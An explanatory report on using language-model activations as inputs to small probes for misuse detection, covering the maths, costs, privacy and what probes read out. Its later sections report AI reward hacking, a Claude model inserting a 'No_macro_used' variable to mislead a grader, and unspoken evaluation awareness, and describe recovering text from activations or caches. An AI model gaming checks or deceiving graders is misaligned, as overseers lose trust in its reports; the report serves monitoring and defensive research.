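# Reusing a Language Model's Internal Activations as Features for Smaller Models

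## What does it mean to reuse a model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For every piece of text it processes, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to make its prediction. Reusing activations means feeding them to a second, much smaller model that answers a different question, such as whether a request seeks help with a weapon or whether an answer is correct. In this report, the large model is called the base model and the small one an auxiliary model. (Elsewhere, "base model" often means a model without instruction tuning.) The usual alternative is a separate classifier, which reads the text itself and shares no computation with the base model. Work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) led Google to put auxiliary models of this kind into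 the public versions of Gemini to look for attempts at misuse.

### From a sentence to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before a transformer processes the unfinished sentence "The ferry stayed in port because of the", software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For simplicity, we assume that each of the eight words is one token. A lookup table then gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding. At this stage, "port" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a harbour or wine.

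The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "port" can take in something from "ferry". The feed-forward part works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a correction and adds it, so that every position carries a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and later layers pick up from it what earlier layers have added. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line, here with the layer number in brackets:

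h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Most auxiliary models take as input the vector h(ℓ), which the stream holds at one position after layer ℓ. This vector is called an activation or a hidden state. Its length is the same at every layer, from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In a model of that size, the vectors for the eight tokens about the ferry contain 8 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, a little over a million.

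In a model that writes text from left to right, attention can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. So the vector at "port" can reflect the ferry but not the reason for the delay, which comes later. Only the vector at the last token can reflect the whole input.

That last vector is also the one from which the prediction comes. After the final layer the model rescales it (the step called layer normalisation, LN below) and multiplies it by a large matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every row yields one number, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

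p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

Here L is the number of layers. "Storm" and "wind" presumably get high probabilities, and "cheese" a very low one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Each new token produces a new vector at every layer.

An auxiliary model takes a copy of the stream as its input. Kramár and colleagues copy it from a single layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) joins the vectors from all the layers of a Claude model end to end into one very long input. In both cases, copying the activations does not change the base model's output.

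### The logistic probe

The model's own last step already suggests how small an auxiliary model can be. Each row of the matrix W asks, in effect, how strongly the final vector points towards one particular token. A probe in its simplest form keeps a single row, fits its weights to a different question, and applies it wherever in the stack it works best:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

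The vector w has as many entries as h. The product w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, b shifts that sum up or down, and the sigmoid converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If h has 4,096 entries, the classifier has 4,097 adjustable numbers, which are the 4,096 weights in w plus b.

The values of w and b are learned from labelled examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons (label 1) and half harmless (label 0). The base model processes each prompt once, a pooling rule reduces the prompt's many vectors to one, and the researchers store the result. The base model is not used again during training, and its weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only w and b to lower the loss, which is −ln(score)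 for a harmful example and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. The loss is small when the score is near the correct label and grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label.

Suppose h has only two dimensions, with h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. If the text is harmful, the loss is 0.20; if it is harmless, the loss is 1.70. Gradient descent, the standard training method, multiplies (label − score) by a step size, then adds the result to b and adds h times the result to w. For a harmful text, the label is 1, so a step size of 0.5 gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.09. The new values are w = (1.68, 0.41) and b = −0.91, which raise the text's score to 0.89. Training repeats this over all the examples many times. Kramár and colleagues go through their whole training set 1,000 times, which is practical because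 they load the stored vectors once and don't have to run Gemini again.

The probe's boundary is the set of vectors that score exactly 0.5. With the original weights, this is the line 1.5x + 0.5y = 1, and the score rises with distance from the line on one side and falls on the other. In 4,096 dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions. The probe can separate harmful from harmless texts only to the extent that the base model has already placed them on different sides of some such surface. Training finds whatever direction best separates the two sets of examples, whether or not that direction corresponds to harm. If the harmful examples differ from the others in some incidental way, such as length or tone, w may well reflect that difference.

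A fitted w also does not carry over to another model. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every question and still require quite different probes.

### Hits, false alarms and rare harms

The classifier flags every text that scores above a threshold someone has chosen. The true positive rate is the share of harmful texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three harmful texts, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the four harmless texts, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 still flags the same two harmful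 texts but no harmless ones. Lowering it to 0.35 flags all three harmful texts and one harmless one.

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, and the harmful text scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

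For a classifier that watches a public service, this number can be badly misleading, because the harms in question are rare. Imagine a million requests of which ten are harmful, and a classifier that finds all ten:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 50% |

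Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, 99 of every 100 flags fall on people who did nothing wrong. If the service refuses flagged requests, it turns away a thousand legitimate users to stop ten harmful requests.

The same arithmetic explains why a probe's score should not be read as the probability that a text is harmful. Suppose half the training set was harmful, and the score of 0.82 in the worked example was an accurate probability for texts drawn from that set. The odds of harm would then be about 4.5 to 1. If only ten in a million requests are harmful, the same evidence gives odds of roughly 1 to 22,000. The score still ranks texts, but the threshold has to come from a test on realistic traffic.

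AUROC is a weak measure here because most of the area under the curve comes from false positive rates too high for any real service. Two hypothetical classifiers show the problem. The first scores 1% of harmless texts above every harmful text and ranks everything else perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.99, but on the million requests it produces about 10,000 false alarms before it catches the first harmful one. The second scores nine tenths of harmful texts above every harmless text and ranks the rest randomly among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is only 0.95, but it would find about nine of the ten harmful requests with no false alarms.

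Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore compute the area with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, between 0.1% and 10%, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. On that measure, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1, the first invented classifier scores 0.5 and the second 0.90, which is the order an operator would want. But the range goes no lower than 0.1%, where the table already has a thousand false alarms. Another approach is to set the same false positive rate for every classifier and compare what they catch. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and count the attacks that get through. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds that minimise a weighted sum of false positives and missed attacks,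 weighting false alarms on innocuous traffic most heavily.

### Where the idea came from

Computer vision researchers were reusing activations before language models made the practice common. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) used OverFeat, a network trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. They took the 4,096 numbers that one of its late layers produced for each image and trained linear classifiers on them for tasks OverFeat hadn't been trained to do. With some extra cropped and rotated training images, their classifier correctly identified flowers from 102 kinds 86.8% of the time. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 80.7%, even though it also used information about where the flower was in the picture.

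Text followed in 2018. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced ELMo, which runs a language model over a sentence, keeps the vectors from all its layers and feeds a weighted sum of them into a model for a particular task. The task model learns the weights of the sum while the language model stays frozen. Adding ELMo to an existing question-answering system raised its F1, a measure that penalises both missed and spurious answers, from 81.1 to 85.8. (ELMo's language model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer.)

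Later that year, *BERT* (2018) compared retraining a large model with leaving it unchanged. BERT is a transformer that reads in both directions, and the paper mostly fine-tuned it, retraining all its weights for each task. For one task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, the paper also tested a frozen BERT, joining the vectors of its last four layers and training a small recurrent network on the result. This reached an F1 of 96.1 on the development data, against 96.4 for the fine-tuned model of the same size. The starting embeddings alone, before any layer had added context, gave 91.0. *BERT* argued that freezing the model is practical because one can do the heavy computation of representing the training data once, then run many experiments on top of it that need little compute.

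The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which aimed to show what happens inside a network rather than to build a better classifier. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed at many points, which take readings without affecting what they measure. Linear probes suit this purpose because training them is a convex problem. Training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution, so a high error reflects the layer rather than bad luck in fitting the probe. In ResNet-50, an image network, probes on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of test images, compared with 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

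The error falls even though no layer can add information about the image that was not already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio explain that the layers change the form of the information so that a linear classifier can use it. The same holds for a probe on a language model. In principle, a separate classifier given the same text has all the information it needs, but an auxiliary model that reads the activations can use the processing the language model has already done.

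### Reading while the base model runs

In all of this early work, researchers ran the large network to get its vectors or to study it. A deployed chatbot, by contrast, already computes the vectors to answer the user, so a probe can use them with little more computation than one weighted sum. Anthropic made an early proposal along these lines in a post about "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to have a hidden tendency to misbehave under certain conditions. If a model that acts deceptively can hardly avoid representing the deception internally, a probe might detect it during deployment regardless of the model's output.

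A probe used live must score an answer while it is still incomplete, early enough to stop it, but each label in the training data covers a whole exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a case in which two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage but only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training pulls the score for the shared passage towards 0.5, since half of its continuations are labelled "harmful". They changed the loss so that the probe could give the passage a low score without penalty and raise the score once harmful content appeared.

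Probe scores can now also trigger actions, although Alain and Bengio meant their probes only to measure, like thermometers. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a high probe score sends the exchange to a classifier that needs more compute, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the exchange. In a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system recorded its verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million. If harmful requests are anywhere near as rare as in the table above, nearly all of those flags are still false alarms, though half as many as at 0.1%.

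By late 2026, cost was no longer the only argument for live reading. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now treats monitors that inspect activations as urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate classifier sees only the text, where unwritten reasoning leaves little trace.

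## How much does reuse save, and what still costs money?

A deployed chatbot already computes its activations, so the only extra cost is running the small model that reads them. An operator who instead has a second language model read every conversation pays the full cost of running that model. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the total cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

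Reuse saves computation only when someone needs the base model's answer anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (learned weights), to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They report that the probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than classifiers made from medium-sized language models, on the stated assumption that the 70B model is already answering users. By their formulas, the 70B model performs about 140 billion operations per token and the 8-billion-parameter Llama about 16 billion. Running the 70B model only to feed a probe would therefore take nearly nine times as much computation as running the smaller model as a separate classifier.

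Reusing activations avoids another run of the base model only if the conversation stays exactly as the model first received it, including its format. Each activation depends on all the tokens before it, so adding an instruction in front of the conversation changes every activation that follows, and the base model has to process the whole text again.

### Operations per token

A probe's weighted sum takes two operations for each number in its input, a multiplication and an addition. If the probe reads every layer, it needs

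2 × layers × width

operations per token, where the width is the length of one activation vector. The usual estimate for a whole language model is 2 × the number of parameters, because nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. This leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. By the formulas of McKenzie and colleagues, that part adds less than 4% for the 70B Llama at 4,000 tokens.

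An all-layer probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, takes 2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion, about 12,000 times as many. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues apply both formulas to Gemma 3 but use 46 layers and a width of 4,096 for the probe, which gives about 377 thousand operations and a ratio of about 21,000. The architecture printout in Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025) shows 62 layers and a width of 5,376, and McKenzie and colleagues use the same two numbers. The 46 may come from the older Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers and a width of 4,608 according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026).

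The table repeats the calculation for other options. Its parameter counts come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and exclude the vision encoder.

| What runs | Operations per token | Share of the base model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Gemma 3 27B | 54 billion | 100% |
| Separate classifier, Gemma 3 4B | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| A second copy of one base-model layer | 0.8 billion | 1.5% |
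| Probe on all 62 layers | 667 thousand | 0.001% |
| Probe on one layer | 11 thousand | 0.00002% |

If the base model costs a million dollars a month to run and costs are proportional to operation counts, the separate classifier adds about $144,000, the all-layer probe about $12, and the one-layer probe about 20 cents. Either probe therefore saves about $144,000, so ratios in the thousands or millions are of little use for budgeting. The saving depends mainly on the size of the separate classifier that the probe replaces. In a real example from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the service by roughly 25%.

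Operation counts also leave out the time spent fetching the activations and starting the probe, which can easily exceed the time spent on arithmetic. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes while a model generates text, and reports timings for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. The simplest probe, which only computed the length of a vector of 768 numbers, took about 24 microseconds, compared with the 0.3 or so implied by its operation count. Eight small neural networks, each reading one layer, added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time GPT-2 took to generate the token. Khatri expects this percentage to be higher on a graphics processor (GPU), where GPT-2 itself would run much faster, but has not yet measured it.

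A probe takes a smaller share of the total time when the model is larger and its answers are longer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports timings for four detectors of made-up answers on Llama 2 7B. Generating an answer took 4.3 seconds on average. The slowest detector, a small transformer, took 6.7 milliseconds per answer, under 0.2% of that time.

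### The remaining costs

Some auxiliary models give up part of the saving to improve their predictions. One method is to append a question to the conversation, such as whether it contains information that enables biological harm, and probe the activation at the question's last token. Every token of the question must pass through the whole base model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the overhead at 3%, which implies that their typical prompt is about 33 times as long as the question. If the prompt were only as long as the question, the computation needed to read it would double.

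The number of extra tokens the base model must process grows with the number of categories to check, and it depends heavily on where the instructions are placed. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, compared two arrangements at OpenAI. Suppose a conversation has 3,000 tokens and is checked for ten categories of forbidden content, each with 50 tokens of instructions. If part of the instructions comes before the conversation, the model must process everything separately for each category, which takes about 30,500 extra tokens. If all the instructions come afterwards, the model can process the conversation once and then each of the ten sets of instructions, for a total of 3,500 extra tokens. The conversation accounts for 3,000 of these only because Tillman and Mossing first convert it to plain text. Appending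 the instructions to the original conversation would leave 500.

Another method is to retrain a copy of the base model's last layer as a classifier. The base model runs as usual up to the layer before, and from there the computation branches, with the original layer producing the answer and the retrained copy the verdict. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use 4.25% as an illustrative cost, since Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential. Their version also needs the appended question, so the figure presumably consists of 3% for the question and 1.25% for one layer in eighty. (In a cascade, nearly all of the cost comes from the expensive classifier to which the probe passes cases.)

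A method that adds little cost can still delay the answer. If the operator wants to check the prompt before the user sees any of the answer, a plain probe can give a result almost as soon as the base model has read the prompt. The appended question and the retrained layer both require more computation by the base model, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues name them as the only single-stage methods they tried that may delay the first token. A small separate classifier can run in parallel, so it need not delay anything. A method that adds 3% to the cost may therefore keep users waiting longer than one that adds 25%. For checking the answer itself, a probe is faster because it can score each token as the base model produces it, while a separate classifier is at least one pass behind.

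Even a plain probe causes some delay if the base model has to wait for its score before writing the next token. Khatri gives the delay per token as the number of activations read, multiplied by the time to copy and score one. The alternative is to queue the activations and let the probe score them while the base model keeps writing. This adds no waiting time, but the user may see harmful text before the probe flags it.

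Extracting the activations takes engineering work. Many operators serve open-weight models with vLLM, a program that processes tokens from many users' requests together and changes the mix at every step. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM by itself gives no access to activations, and they offer an IBM plug-in that does. Because the mix changes, Khatri's software has to match vectors to requests again at each step. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer returns two vectors whose sum is the residual stream. A programmer who copies only the first gets the output of the feed-forward part, and a probe trained on the residual stream will produce worthless scores from it without any error message. Making one request wait for a probe also delays all the others in the batch.

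Some of these difficulties are already shrinking. vLLM normally saves time by replaying recorded sequences of GPU instructions, but the replay skips the code that Khatri's software uses to copy activations, so operators have to turn replay off. The November 2026 version of the IBM plug-in includes the copying in the recording, and Ko and colleagues report only a small slowdown.

A fitted probe does not carry over to a new base model, so the operator has to run the training texts through the new model and fit the probe again. Khatri warns that even a new checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, can make a probe worse. An operator can avoid retraining by keeping a frozen copy of the old model running for the probe to read, but then pays to run a second full model. Retraining takes a modest amount of computing. McKenzie and colleagues needed two GPUs to produce the activations and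 at most two hours on one GPU to train probes on them. Their entire project cost about $7,000 in computing, including failed experiments and training the separate classifiers they used for comparison.

Labels can be the larger expense. A label saying that a request seeks help with a weapon describes only the text, so it can be reused when the base model changes. Labels for wrong answers have to be collected again, because a new base model makes different mistakes. To train probes that recognise wrong answers, Tillman and Mossing had a version of GPT-4o answer each question five times and had a language model mark the answers against a key. Both steps would have to be repeated for a new base model. Asking a language model to judge each request or answer directly requires no labelled examples, and may well be cheaper for a service with little traffic.

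### Storing activations

Saving activations for training takes a lot of space. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 8,192 bytes, so a million tokens take 8.2 GB for one layer and 262 GB for all layers of a 32-layer model. The text itself takes 2 MB at two bytes per token, the figure *Llama Scope* (2024) uses, so one layer's activations take 4,096 times as much space.

Disk space is still cheap. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month, and at that rate 8.2 GB costs about 20 cents a month. Reading speed and memory are tighter limits. Training a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many simpler features) on Gemma 2 9B can require reading more than a gigabyte of activations per second from disk, according to *How Small Can We Go?* (2026). Long texts also fill up memory. A single prompt of 900,000 tokens,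 about the length of the longest that Kramár and colleagues use, would take 7.4 GB for one layer at a width of 4,096. Because of data this large, training on long texts cost them 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Whether to store activations or recompute them depends mostly on how many layers are used. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them for probes that read one layer. They note that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probe reads all the layers, instead advise running the base model again during training. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training another kind of network on activations from every layer, supports both storing and recomputing. Its datasets contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and the stored activations typically take up several terabytes, but storing them is still more efficient when training uses the same activations many times.

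Pooling activations before saving them reduces storage to one vector per text. At a width of 4,096, the pooled activations for the 70,000 training prompts of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues would take up about 0.6 GB, regardless of prompt length. However, switching to a different pooling rule would require running the base model again. Storing each number in one byte instead of two also halves the space. *How Small Can We Go?* found that a suitable one-byte format changed the features of sparse autoencoders less than running the base model at 16-bit precision did. The rounding may affect probes just as little, but the experiment did not include them.

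### Who has access to the activations

Only someone who runs the model has access to its activations. A company that uses a model through an API gets back only text, while the activations stay on the provider's servers. Without the weights, the company can't recompute the activations from the text either. It can still use a separate classifier, which works with any model because it needs only the text.

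The company could also run an open-weight model over the same conversations and train a probe on that model's activations. But it would be running the model only to obtain features, so reuse would save nothing once the system was in service. Running the 8-billion-parameter Llama would take the same 16 billion operations per token as running a separate classifier of that size. The company might still prefer the probe because training one takes less computing than retraining a whole model.

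A provider could run probes for its customers and return only the scores, which take a few bytes each. Sending the activations would be cumbersome, since those from all the layers of Gemma 3 27B take up 667 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Khatri's software includes an example server that returns a probe's result along with the model's answer. Without such a service, API customers have only the probes their provider has chosen to run, and Google's and Anthropic's are designed to detect the kinds of misuse those companies want to stop. A business that wants to catch something else, such as answers that contradict its refund policy, would have to host an open-weight model. If it already hosts one to serve its customers, it can reuse that model's activations, and the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

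## What information do activations carry?

A layer of a language model cannot add information about the text. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that no computation on a message X can increase its mutual information with another quantity Y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The success of probes therefore looks paradoxical, because a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation can pick out requests for help with a weapon, while no weighted sum of the letters in those requests would come close.

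### What a limited reader can use

The paradox arises because mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. Such a message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but it is useless to anyone who can't break it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

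H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f(Y given X) that any predictor f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss the reader can reach without access to X. The usable information, I_V, is H_V(Y) minus the lowest loss the reader can reach with access to X. If V contains only logistic probes, the usable information in an activation is the best constant guess's loss minus the best probe's loss.

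Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 if a user writes in French and 0 if in English, and the second is 1 if the user wants the reply in French and 0 if in English. All four combinations are equally common, and the probe has to tell whether the two languages differ. A constant guess of 50% costs one bit per text, and a logistic probe on the two entries can do no better, because any weight that helps with one combination hurts with another. The usable information is zero, although the two entries settle the answer completely. Now let a layer add a third entry, the product of the first two. The sum

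first + second − 2 × product

is 1 when the languages differ and 0 when they match, so a probe can bring its loss as close to zero as it likes. The usable information has risen to one bit. The layer learned nothing new about the user. It did a multiplication that the probe was unable to do.

Computation can thus create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. How much it creates depends on the model that reads the activations. A large separate classifier can do the multiplication itself, so it gains less from the base model's work than a probe does. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from a limited sample. The guarantee is tighter when V is a simple set of predictors, because a rich set can overfit.

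### Facts about the model

The data processing inequality limits what activations reveal about the text, but activations also depend on the model's weights, so they can carry information about the model itself. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues asked seven models the same 500 trivia questions. Pythia-160M, a small research model, answered fewer than 10% correctly, while Qwen2.5-7B answered more than 60% correctly. A question's wording can suggest that it is hard, but a model's activations might also show whether that particular model knows the answer, which the wording alone can't.

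This may give probes an advantage that does not shrink as separate classifiers improve. Even a classifier that interprets text very well can only estimate what another model has learned, unless it was trained on data about that model's past performance.

### Recovering the text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, the mapping from a prompt to its last-token vector is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors. This holds even though several steps inside a transformer, such as layer normalisation, can turn different vectors into the same one and so could lose part of the text.

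The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve in a plane. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Randomly drawn weights therefore give them different vectors with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

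The proof does not cover the rounding that real computers do, so the researchers also looked for collisions directly. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted any pair less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. They found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

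The SipIt algorithm recovers text from the vectors that one layer produced at every position. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the matching vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds each, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. An attacker needs the model's weights as well as the activations.

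Anyone who stores activations for training probes is therefore storing the users' text, even if they delete the original conversations and keep only one vector per token. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to activations as to text. That is a legal opinion from computer scientists, but the technical point behind it is solid.

Keeping only one vector per text makes the attack harder. The last-token vector determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering it to future work. An attacker who already has a list of candidate texts can instead run each one through the model and see which produces the closest vector. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tried to block this kind of attack by adding random noise to the vector before storing it. On Mistral-7B, one noise design cut the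 attacker's success from about 94% to 7%, but success rose to 100% when the attacker took the shape of the noise into account. None of the 1,536 noise settings that Bell tested gave even moderate privacy while keeping the vector moderately useful to the base model for predicting the next token. A probe that answers a single yes-or-no question may tolerate more noise, so its stored training data could be somewhat easier to protect.

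The risk exists even without probes, because most serving software keeps a key-value cache to avoid repeating work. This cache holds vectors that the attention layers have computed from the residual stream. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to reconstruct a user's input from a stolen cache. In one, the attacker appends an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" and lets the model continue.

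### What researchers have read out

The whole input text can be recovered from a model's activations, so finding a particular fact about the text in them is unsurprising. The useful findings are about what a simple model can extract from them. The best-known example is harmfulness, which is a property of the text alone, and the probes in Gemini and Claude depend on extracting it.

Probes can also predict some traits of the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes linear probes for age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The probes were trained on synthetic conversations, between 2,400 and 4,500 per trait, and invented users may well reveal their traits more clearly than real ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports more modest results from probes on a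 Gemma and a Llama model. They generally did better than random guessing and than always naming the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. Kimi, a larger model that the researchers asked to infer the traits from the conversation, beat the largest-group guess only for gender and English proficiency. Some conversations reveal too little about the person for any reader to infer these traits well.

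Factual uncertainty is a fact about the model, so one might expect probes to do especially well there. In the trivia experiment of Roy and colleagues, they did not. Their linear probes predicted whether an answer would be wrong with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on the model. For comparison, the researchers scored each answer by the probabilities the model had given to its own tokens, which takes no training at all. This simple measure was better in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. For Pythia-6.9B it reached 0.761 against the probe's 0.660. (The paper's abstract gives a larger gap, 0.157, which does not match these figures.)

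Roy and colleagues think the probe's real advantage is that it can give a warning before the model has written anything. At that point its AUROC was 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B, which is a weak signal. The advantage may also be smaller than they suggest, because an operator could instead check how spread out the first-token probabilities are, and the model computes those from the same vector the probe reads. The experiment compared the probe only with averages over the whole answer. A later section covers probes that judge finished answers.

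Researchers now look for signs of cheating in activations because language models increasingly work as agents. In training, an agent earns a reward when an automatic check accepts its work, and it may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. These figures don't measure how often a model stole an answer, because the label covers recognising an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying a solution from memory against instructions.

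To find the signal, the researchers started from simple synthetic examples of code and took a difference of means:

v = average activation on cheating examples − average activation on honest examples

The product v·h then measures how far a new activation h points in the cheating direction. To check what the direction responds to, they looked for passages of ordinary web text that gave high values. One was about manufacturers who build computers to do well on a speed test rather than in actual use, and another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These passages are good evidence that v tracks the general idea of gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the code examples. But the direction also responds when a model merely reads about someone else's cheating, so a high value doesn't establish that the model is cheating, much less that it "knows" it is cheating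 in the sense of the title.

Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked well outside their training data. The company has a commercial interest in these results because it sells interpretability software and promotes these monitors as a way to watch training runs.

### Content the model did not write down

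A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method, developed by Anthropic researchers. It uses two modified copies of the base model. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. The finished pairs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery.

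This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are in English because both copies first train on summaries of the preceding text and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The method takes too much compute for routine monitoring, so it is useful here as evidence of what activations contain.

Activations can carry information that does not appear in the model's written output. In one training run, an early Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of code shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Descriptions of its activations referred to the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The written output mentioned neither a grader nor an attempt to mislead one.

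Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested on 16 evaluations. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them.

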